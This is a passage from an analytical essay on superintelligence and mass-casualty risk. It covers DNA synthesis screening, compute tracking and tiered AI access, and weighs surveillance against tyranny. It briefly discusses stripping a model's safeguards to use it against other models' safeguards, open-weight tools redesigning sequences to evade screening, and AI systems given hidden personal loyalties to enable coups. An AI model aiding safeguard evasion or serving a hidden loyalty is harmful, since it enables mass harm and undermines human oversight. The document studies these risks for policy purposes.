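The obstacle with the most evidence behind it is hands-on skill. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that AI is helping researchers much less with lab experiments than with other work. Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, still think a lack of hands-on skill is a poor safeguard against misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on the roughly 60 years of laboratory experience that they and their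 colleagues have between them to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills.

A superintelligence could weaken this obstacle by coaching people better, or remove it by doing the work itself. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an early step, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment, so the user needs less expertise. But people built the laboratory, stocked it and repaired it when equipment failed, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. For now, the owner of such a laboratory needs the skill instead of the user, but that will change once robots can build and maintain laboratories.

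AI models may also refuse to help. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, though the trial used mid-2025 models and developers have since added stronger safeguards. A superintelligent model would be much better at recognising a harmful project disguised as a series of innocent questions. But an owner who removed its safeguards could use the same intelligence for such a project, and could also use it to get round other models' safeguards.

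Few people want to cause mass death, which Amodei calls the best objection to his own view. A contagious weapon might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. It might also take months of patient work. Nielsen adds that violence between people has declined over four centuries, even as technology greatly increased what one person could do. He credits better norms and institutions for the decline.

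A superintelligence would shorten the months of work, so the need for patience would protect people less. It would not give anyone the wish to kill, but it could give the ability to so many people that at least one of them would almost certainly have that wish, even though it is very rare. Amodei also points to terrorists such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who had both the wish and the patience. One such group may be enough if the weapon spreads by itself.

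Getting materials and equipment is a separate obstacle, which the Active Site trial did not test because it gave everyone a stocked laboratory. Forecasters seem to think that obstacles other than skill matter a good deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they expected that if a future trial found AI made beginners five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

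Suppose that an attack takes knowledge, skill and materials, and that a would-be attacker has an independent one-in-ten chance of obtaining each. One in 1,000 will have all three, so 8,000 would-be attackers will produce eight attacks. If AI gives all of them the knowledge, the number of attacks rises to 80, and if it also gives them the skill, to 800. Nine in ten would still fail because they couldn't get the materials. Superintelligence would probably help least with materials, because advice alone doesn't provide them. But it might discover a method that needs only common ones, as in the "easy nukes" scenario, where the ingredients were glass, metal and a battery.

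## Could narrower controls do the job?

An attacker with the knowledge and skill still fails without the materials. Governments could therefore take a middle position, guarding the few things every attacker needs and leaving the rest of life unwatched. For example, a government that could keep dangerous stretches of DNA away from plotters would have much less reason to put cameras in people's homes.

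### Bostrom's partial measures

Bostrom lists narrower controls for biology, such as checks on staff in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. He also suggests licences for amateurs who want to do genetic engineering at home, and limits on access to some of the newest instruments and information.

Staff checks have to identify the rare dangerous insider, such as Bruce Ivins, the suspected anthrax attacker. The other measures are meant to keep outsiders from getting the means of attack.

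Bostrom thinks restricting materials works very well against some threats and not at all against others. It fails if too many parts of the economy need the materials, or if everybody already has them when somebody discovers the dangerous use.

### Why specialists chose DNA

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide published by the American think tank IFP and written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, compares synthetic DNA with more than 200 other things that governments might control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and finds it the most promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen needs synthetic DNA, including building a virus from its published genetic code. An order for DNA reveals who the customer is and what they want to make, whereas an order for pipettes reveals almost nothing. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make at home, and only about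 200 companies worldwide sell it.

Price is no longer a barrier. Scientists spent $300,000 building the poliovirus from scratch in 2002, and the same genetic material now costs less than $1,000.

A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. It also checks the customer's institution and publications, and whether they are on a sanctions list. If something looks wrong, it can ask questions, refuse the order or tell the police. Comparing sequences is cheap. Checking customers used to be the expensive part, but IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer, with no loss of accuracy. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210.

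Many large suppliers have screened voluntarily for over a decade, but others haven't, because screening costs them money and mostly benefits other people. In 2025 the guide's authors had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to their shared office without being asked any questions.

### Whom the new American rule binds

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, a national policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA, which comes fully into force in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more "letters" of genetic code, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records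 for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and send suppliers fake orders for dangerous sequences. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The policy also covers bench-top synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. A certified machine must not run any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. Such a machine would be a real-life version of the home medicine printer that makes only what a central service approves.

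Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from suppliers that do not screen. This leaves an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens outside the screening requirement, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market, but neither is law.

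*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further objections from American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could order many pieces of DNA shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy applies only to new bench-top machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back the many machines already in use but doesn't require them to. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work so quickly.

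Other countries have gone less far or are still deciding. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that Britain has voluntary guidance and that a New Zealand bill has stalled over its rules on genetic modification. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would bind every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, but Mehta and Hopkins don't expect it to be adopted until 2027. China has no national rule, though some of its largest suppliers screen voluntarily.

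American rules can still influence foreign companies, because American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. IFP mentions a German supplier that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. But the United States, China and the EU together have only about 70 per cent of the companies that sell gene-length DNA, so compulsory screening in all three would still leave about 30 per cent uncovered. The gap is wider if suppliers of shorter pieces are included. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) find in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify, though some may screen without advertising it.

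### What 80 per cent coverage would buy

IFP's targets for 2030 are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) repeated these targets in November.

Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen, that they catch nine dangerous orders in ten, and that an attacker chooses a supplier at random. The chance that the order gets through is

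0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

If a refused attacker can try another supplier, the chance of success within three attempts is 63 per cent. If every refusal leads to an arrest, the chance stays at 28 per cent. Reporting suspicious customers is therefore about as important as refusing them.

IFP's own model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, includes the same attacker choices and adds the possibility that fear of detection prevents the attempt. In the model, screening achieves very little when few suppliers do it, but its benefits grow quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60 per cent. The guide compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where LoJack was sold, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did.

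The comparison is less reassuring for mass destruction. A car thief wants to stay out of prison, but someone who expects to die in an attack may not care, though even that person would prefer not to be arrested beforehand. The effect also depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen. American scientists will have to know which suppliers are certified, so attackers can probably find out too, and will avoid them. Stopping 72 per cent of first attempts is also far short of the 99.999 per cent that policing alone had to achieve in the earlier illustration, so screening on this scale is useful only in combination with other protections.

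### Checking an order without reading it

A drug company's DNA order may reveal a product that it has spent years developing, and a readable list of every dangerous sequence would help attackers. Structured transparency, which Bostrom suggested as a safeguard for surveillance, can deal with both problems because the check needs to reveal only whether the order contains something dangerous.

A standard method in cryptography can do this. Real systems use enormous numbers, but small ones show how it works. In this example, we replace each result with its remainder after dividing by 23, so 81 becomes 12.

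1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping fragments and turns each into a number by a public rule. Suppose that one fragment becomes 3.
2. The software disguises the number by raising it to a secret power, which it chooses afresh each time. With a power of 4, it gets 81, which becomes 12. It sends the 12 to a screening service.
3. The service raises 12 to its own secret power, 7, and sends back the result, 16. It can't tell what the fragment was, because another fragment with another disguise could also have produced 12.
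4. The software removes its disguise by raising 16 to the power 3, which gives 2. (This works because powers repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, and 4 × 3 is one more than 11.) The answer is the same as 3 raised to the power 7, so the service has scrambled the fragment with its key without either side revealing a secret.
5. A separate computer holds the list of dangerous fragments, which the service scrambled in advance with the same key. If 2 is on the list, the computer raises an alarm. A harmless fragment whose number was 4 would have come out as 8, which is not on the list.

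A person needs to examine an order only if it triggers an alarm. The computer with the list can't read harmless orders because it doesn't have the key, and a thief who stole the list couldn't read the list either. But someone who could submit unlimited orders might discover what was on the list by trial and error, so the service has to limit who can use it.

SecureDNA, a free screening system, already works this way. IFP reports that it can check DNA fragments as short as 30 letters with few false alarms.

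The supplier still has to know the sequence to make it, so the method hides the order only from those who run the screening. A bench-top machine could give customers more privacy, because the sequence would never have to leave the laboratory in readable form. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* concludes that cryptography can allow central screening even for machines with no network connection.

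Orders are harder to check privately when a dangerous sequence is split into short pieces. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 letters, so a random one will practically never match a list of a million dangerous fragments. But there are only about a billion sequences of 15 letters, so around one random fragment in 1,000 would match a list of that size. Because short fragments match by chance this often, someone has to look at several orders together to see whether they add up to something dangerous. Work has begun on a clearing house that would do this across the industry. It would have to link a customer's purchases from different companies, so it would learn more about that customer than a check on one order does.

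### Tracking computing power

Governments could also try to control the AI that might help an attacker. Training the most capable models takes many specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few manufacturers. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take 3,000 chips a little over three months, which would be hard for someone to do at home.

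Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that wants to sell a model in the EU must notify the European Commission if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and must then assess and reduce the serious risks the model poses. The Act doesn't limit how much computation a company may use or require a record of who owns the chips.

The United States briefly had a reporting rule too. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump withdrew the order in 2025. The threshold for biology was lower because a specialised model can be dangerous with a thousandth of the training computation, which also makes it much harder to find.

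*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes much stronger controls. Developers would report all the computation they used to train and run large models, and the law would cap both. Security hardware in the chips, like that in modern phones, would enforce the caps. Aguirre thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make the chips. He wants to stop anyone from building AGI, so his proposal would mean giving up some technological progress as well as controlling a bottleneck.

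Any fixed threshold weakens as training methods improve, as do the chip controls in Plan A. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, a model that took 3,000 chips to train would take fewer than 40 after four years. Copying a finished model takes almost no computation, so tracking large training runs helps only if somebody acts on the information before copies spread.

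### Tiers of access

With tiered access, a company offers its most dangerous capabilities only to customers it has approved. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the clearest current example. Because the company keeps the model on computers it controls, it can refuse certain requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the model.

This is the company's own policy, so it binds only the company's customers. It doesn't protect against an approved scientist who turns out to be a murderer, or against a thief who copies the model. It also keeps a capability scarce only while open-weight models lack it.

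Sentinel Bio is supporting work on a credential that a researcher could earn once and show to both DNA suppliers and AI companies. IFP hopes this would spare honest scientists repeated checks and reveal suspicious patterns that no single company could see. The system could also give its operator a detailed record of every biologist's work. A system built on structured transparency might confirm that a researcher was approved without revealing which companies they used, but it would be worse at finding suspicious patterns.

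The table shows how much of this was in place by late 2026.

| Control | In use | Adopted, not yet fully in force | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA orders | Voluntary screening, private checking software | Compulsory certified suppliers for federally funded American research | Rules for the whole American and EU markets, a clearing house for split orders |
| Bench-top machines | Many machines outside the new American rule | Screening of every job on certified new machines | Security certificates, screening of the chemicals they use |
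| Computing power | Notification of large training runs under EU law | | Full accounting, legal caps, limits built into chips |
| AI models | Companies' own tiers of access | | A shared credential for researchers |

### The bottleneck condition

Narrow controls are enough if every route to mass destruction requires something scarce and observable. It is scarce if attackers can't easily make it themselves and only a few suppliers can provide it. It is observable if those suppliers can see who is getting it and can tell a dangerous use from an ordinary one. Every country with such suppliers must also require them to make these checks.

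The word "every" makes this a very demanding condition. Several independent checks can make one route very secure. But if another route avoids AI companies and DNA suppliers, determined attackers will take it, and improving the existing checks will hardly help.

"Easy nukes" fails the test because glass, metal and batteries are in every home, and buying them would not look suspicious. Discovery might be an earlier bottleneck if only a superintelligence could find the method, since a few guarded laboratories could then keep it secret. But if ten laboratories each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it every year, the chance of keeping it secret for a decade would be only 37 per cent. After one leak, anybody could pass on the instructions in a few sentences, and only something like universal monitoring could stop people from using them.

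Narrower controls would work much better against a pathogen that an attacker can make only with ordered DNA. The DNA is scarce, screeners can learn from an order what the buyer might be making, and governments could realistically bring most suppliers under the same rules. For this threat, good screening might make a freedom tag unnecessary.

The bottleneck disappears if attackers can print the DNA themselves. IFP expects bench-top machines to spread and to make longer sequences, and says that nobody in the world works full-time on securing them. Manufacturers can add controls to new machines much more easily than to thousands already in laboratories, so the next few years matter a great deal. An attacker might also avoid synthesis by altering a live pathogen. According to the guide, this is far easier than building one from nothing, and collections of live pathogens are a bottleneck of comparable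 importance. In 王's report, Gronvall makes a similar objection to the American policy, arguing that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

Open-weight models could weaken the bottleneck even if people still had to order their DNA. They could help an attacker find a route that avoids screening, or redesign a dangerous sequence so that the screening software doesn't recognise it. According to IFP, researchers showed that protein-design tools from around 2023 could already redesign sequences in this way. Developers have since updated the software, and researchers who tested a few harmless proteins redesigned in the same way found that they did not reliably keep their function. This is somewhat reassuring, but it could change as design tools improve.

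Screeners can use AI too, for example to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do instead of comparing it with known threats. Google DeepMind has also shown that it can hide a mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing them, as NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes. The mark could help a supplier recognise where a design came from, but an attacker with an open-weight tool could presumably remove the part of the tool that adds the mark.

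If controls at one bottleneck fail, the authorities can move them to another. If people no longer order DNA, the authorities can control the machines that print it or, if those machines become common, the chemicals they use. IFP already recommends screening those chemicals. But each move brings the checks closer to what people do in their own laboratories and homes. If somebody invented a machine that made its own chemicals from sugar and air, the authorities might be left with only its owner to monitor.

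IFP presents DNA screening as a way to gain time for vaccines, protective equipment and other defences, which it expects to take years even with help from AI. A bottleneck that lasts ten years could therefore be extremely valuable. But people would stay protected after it failed only if the defences were in place or someone had found another bottleneck by then.

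## Would the remedy be more dangerous than the threat?

If the bottlenecks fail before the defences are ready, people are left with Bostrom's two broad remedies, preventive policing and strong global governance. Both would give some people enormous power over everyone else, and those people might do more harm than the attackers would have.

### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despots and make people guarded in what they say. Democracies could misuse it too. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people with unusual habits or unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous.

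He worries about the loss of competition and variety under global governance. When one country among 200 adopts a terrible ideology, its people can see that others live better. A world government would be a single point of failure, because rulers with a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. It would also be more remote from its citizens than a national government, so they might consider it less legitimate and find it harder to keep officials acting in the public interest.

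He doesn't deny any of this in his replies, but he thinks designers could reduce the danger, for instance by making a surveillance system run only when several independent bodies agree. However, as 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out, power-seeking people in authority may remove other people's safeguards once these become inconvenient.

That also weakens Bostrom's argument that a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. He doesn't estimate how likely this is.

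### How AI could make tyranny last

Even a short tyranny can be as deadly as a black ball. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years and murdered about a quarter of the population, according to 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*. A world government that murdered the same share would kill about two billion people, more than the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's definition of devastation. The Khmer Rouge lost power when Vietnam invaded, but a world government would have no neighbour to invade it.

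Tyrants have also depended on other people. In his 2026 essay, Amodei argues that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumanely those people will act. AI police and soldiers might have no such limits. Dictators need a coalition of supporters, who can abandon them, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think a loyal automated army and bureaucracy could remove that need.

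Someone could use the same technology to overthrow a democracy. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, summarises an analysis of AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A leader could obtain AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the state's institutions. Somebody could hide a secret loyalty in systems that appear to serve the public. A small group could also have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. All three would be more dangerous in a country with a High-tech Panopticon, because whoever controlled the AI that interpreted the recordings would know at once who was organising resistance.

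Forethought suggests requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it. The essay also warns that a democracy that came to dominate the world might not stay democratic once its rulers no longer needed anybody's labour or military service. This is a serious problem for any future that relies on one benevolent superpower.

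A tyranny is much worse if it never ends. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a ruler without rivals could achieve lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard ever to change:

1. The ruler trains an AI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. The AI runs the country, or the ruler designs every police and military robot to obey the constitution.
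3. The ruler stores copies of the AI in several places, so that nobody can easily destroy them all.
4. As later versions learn, the original AI checks that their goals haven't changed.

The essay compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. A ruler's death might not end the regime either. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, or train an AI to imitate it closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

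All this requires AI whose goals stay fixed, which developers don't yet know how to guarantee. The permanent worldwide version also requires one power to get far ahead of the rest. Forethought is not confident that these things will happen, but thinks a dominant world power is reasonably likely in the decades after AGI.

Lock-in also doesn't require surveillance. Rulers might design the next generation, most of whom could be AIs, to support the regime, and they wouldn't need to spy on citizens who were certain never to rebel. A society could therefore reject the freedom tag and still lose its freedom. Surveillance might even help to protect that freedom, because it could catch people plotting a coup, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note. Only the risk of tyranny that surveillance adds should count against it, not the risk that AI would create anyway.

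### The evidence from existing surveillance

Amodei notes that China's government already uses AI surveillance in its repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Democracies have misused surveillance too. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society in Poland. Both cases involved spyware on the phones of selected targets, not AI that watched everybody. In 2023, Polish voters removed the governing party despite its use of spyware.

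There is also some evidence of conformity. Kasirzadeh cites a 2024 study by Murray and colleagues that documents self-censorship in several societies and links it to the introduction of AI surveillance. Because this is a correlation, it is hard to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the governments that choose to install it.

These cases support the claim that governments misuse surveillance, including governments that voters can remove. They are much weaker evidence that AI makes tyranny last, because no regime has yet had AI good enough to replace its police and soldiers.

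That claim has to rest on predictions. Amodei thinks that a sufficiently powerful AI could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. He doubts that American law would prevent all such surveillance. He thinks it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation in public. In the past nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could use them to work out the loyalties of most citizens.

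Amodei calls domestic mass surveillance entirely illegitimate and would support a new law, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, against such abuses. Taken literally, this would rule out the High-tech Panopticon even if its software looked only for weapons. He worries more about powerful actors using AI to seize control than about small groups using it to kill, and he warns that an overreaction to AI terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. He can maintain this position as long as narrower controls and defences work. If they failed, he would have to accept either mass surveillance or the attacks.

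The harm could also build up without any coup. Kasirzadeh argues that many smaller harms from AI, including the loss of trust that surveillance causes, could gradually weaken societies until a shock they would once have survived destroys them. In that case, a surveillance system could leave civilisation less able to recover from the attacks it missed. Kasirzadeh's imagined world of 2040 shows how this might happen, but not how likely it is.

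### Could surveillance create more attackers?

Surveillance might also enlarge the apocalyptic residual, as Ćirković argued in *Global Policy* in 2025. He suggests that as surveillance and policing grow, a society may slide towards totalitarianism, which radicalises more people. The larger residual makes the world more vulnerable, and governments may respond with still more surveillance.

Ćirković describes two ways totalitarianism could have this effect. Some people adopt its contempt for life, as in the Spanish fascist slogan "Long live death!" Others, like Ye Wenjie in *The Three-Body Problem*, come to hate humanity because of what the regime has done to them.

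His evidence is thin. Besides the novel, he cites scholars of totalitarianism such as Hannah Arendt and Raymond Aron, who described the morbid ideology of such regimes. He doesn't count would-be mass killers or compare heavily watched countries with lightly watched ones. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism, not because of a totalitarian state.

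Ćirković wants researchers to study how people join the residual, and governments to work to reduce it, before anyone resorts to a High-tech Panopticon. But he calls only his proposed map of dangerous technologies a prerequisite for more oversight. He also concedes that Bostrom's measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat, and that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon might be necessary.

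The importance of the vicious circle depends on how good the policing is. Suppose there are 8,000 attackers and surveillance stops half of them, leaving 4,000. If resentment of the surveillance doubles the number of attackers, 8,000 get through and the system has achieved nothing. If surveillance stops 99 per cent, resentment would have to multiply the attackers by 100 to cancel the benefit. In general, the system makes matters worse if it multiplies the number of attackers by more than

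1 ÷ (1 − share of attackers stopped).

The objection is therefore strongest against crude, partial surveillance, which is probably what a frightened government would install first. The objection would usually fail against nearly perfect policing, unless the system radicalised some of the people who ran it. A single one of them might then be able to switch the system off or help an attacker avoid it.

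### Weighing the two risks

The remedy is worth having if it removes more expected harm than it adds. Leaving aside its everyday costs, that means

fall in catastrophe risk × severity × duration > rise in tyranny risk × severity × duration.

Severity is the share of the value of human life lost in a year, and duration is how many years the loss lasts. Duration accounts for reversibility, because a harm that people can't undo lasts much longer.

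Suppose, purely for illustration, that surveillance and global governance would cut the chance of a catastrophe this century from 20 to 5 per cent, but raise the chance of a worldwide tyranny from 5 to 10 per cent. The catastrophe would kill a quarter of humanity, and each victim would lose 40 years of life. The tyranny would make everyone's life a quarter less valuable for 40 years. Either would be as bad as everyone losing 0.25 × 40 = 10 years of life.

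On average, the remedy then prevents a loss of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 years and causes a loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 years, so it is worth having. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

| Assumptions | Years of loss prevented | Years of loss added | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.5 | 0.5 | Build |
| The tyranny lasts 400 years | 1.5 | 5 | Refuse |
| Narrower controls have already cut catastrophe risk to 6%, and the remedy cuts it to 1.5% | 0.45 | 0.5 | Refuse |
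| The tyranny lasts 400 years, but the catastrophe would end a human race that would otherwise have lasted 1,000 years | 150 | 5 | Build |
| The tyranny lasts 400 years, but the remedy lowers its probability by 2 percentage points | 1.5 | −2 | Build |

The comparison depends heavily on how long the tyranny lasts. In the first case, the two sides would balance if the tyranny lasted 120 years. A lasting tyranny harms each new generation, whereas a catastrophe that kills a quarter of humanity happens once and the survivors can rebuild. If AI can make a regime permanent, people should accept the remedy only if it adds very little risk of tyranny or prevents something equally permanent, such as extinction.

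Forethought argues that even human extinction might not be the end of civilisation. If most other mammals survived, the essay estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that another species would eventually rebuild it. If all life on Earth died, it estimates about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Somebody who thinks these civilisations would be as good as ours might value preventing human extinction 75 per cent less. That would reduce the 150 in the table to about 38, which is still far more than 5.

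The third row shows why narrower controls matter even if they are imperfect. Good DNA screening would remove some of the danger that justifies the Panopticon, without making the Panopticon any less useful to a tyrant. The last row is Bostrom's argument about calm times. If he is right that a careful project would make tyranny less likely, the remedy reduces both dangers and there is no trade-off between them. That claim deserves more investigation than it has received, because it could settle the question by itself.

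The everyday effects of surveillance could also decide whether it does more harm than good. Suppose no tyrant ever appeared, but being recorded made everyone's life 1 per cent worse for a century. Humanity would lose the equivalent of one year of life. Added to the 0.5 in the first case, this loss would cancel the whole benefit. But Bostrom expects surveillance to reduce crime sharply, which might make many people's lives more than 1 per cent better.

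Some people would reject this kind of calculation altogether, because they think recording an innocent person is wrong even when it makes everybody safer. They might make an exception to save a billion lives, but they would want much stronger evidence of the danger than an average can provide.

### Until the defences catch up

The answer also depends on how long people would need the remedy. Defences may eventually end the vulnerability to engineered disease. MacAskill and Moorhouse list possible ones, including germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stockpiles of protective equipment and better tracking of new pathogens. "Easy nukes" might leave the world permanently vulnerable, since nobody knows how to protect a city from a nuclear explosion inside it.

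If there were a 0.5 per cent chance each year that somebody turned the surveillance system into a tyranny, the total risk would be about 10 per cent over 20 years, 39 per cent over a century and 92 per cent over 500 years. People could reasonably accept the risk during an emergency, but if the powers last indefinitely, tyranny becomes almost certain unless the yearly risk keeps falling.

Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people vote to renew them, perhaps every 20 years. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements, and its founders started to negotiate permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped to persuade countries other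 than the United States to join.

Intelsat is an encouraging example of how to start an institution, but a poor guide to ending one that holds great power. A government with a surveillance system could use it to identify and arrest the people who wanted to shut it down, which nobody could do with a satellite network. The government could also exaggerate the threat before each vote and claim that the evidence was secret.

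If the powers had a fixed expiry date, they might lapse before the vaccines were ready. A rule that ended them once the defences worked would avoid this, but somebody would have to judge when that was. An independent body would be a better judge than the police, who would have a reason to delay because they would lose their jobs when the powers ended.

AI could make the promise more believable. The methods that could lock in a tyranny could also lock in a limit, for example by making the monitoring software stop unless citizens renewed its mandate. But a mistake in the rule would be just as hard to correct. Attackers might prevent the vote, for instance, and the system would shut down in the middle of their attack.

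If Ćirković is right about radicalisation, there could be more willing attackers when the surveillance ended than when it began, and defences would have to be good enough to cope with the larger number. A careful government might therefore reduce the surveillance in stages and watch for signs of trouble, although a slow withdrawal would also give it more opportunities to decide to keep the surveillance.

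A hopeful story can include harsh emergency powers if it shows how they end. If the powers are permanent, the writer has to show that life under them is good. At a minimum, citizens should be able to replace the people who run the system, criticise it safely and change the laws on everything except mass destruction. Tegmark's benevolent dictator fails this test because nobody can remove it.

Surveillance powers are harder to keep temporary while invention continues, because a new vulnerability may appear before the last one is closed. A series of emergency powers, each with its own expiry date, could amount to permanent surveillance. The cycle would end only when people had discovered nearly everything there is to discover, which might happen much sooner if AI greatly accelerates research.

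But Forethought points out that new technology can also upset established regimes. Once invention ended, a regime would have one less threat to fear, so its powers might become hardest to remove at about the time people stopped needing them. Withdrawing the powers one by one would be safer than keeping them all until the world was safe from every threat. For example, the monitoring of biology could end once clean air and fast vaccines had made engineered diseases manageable.
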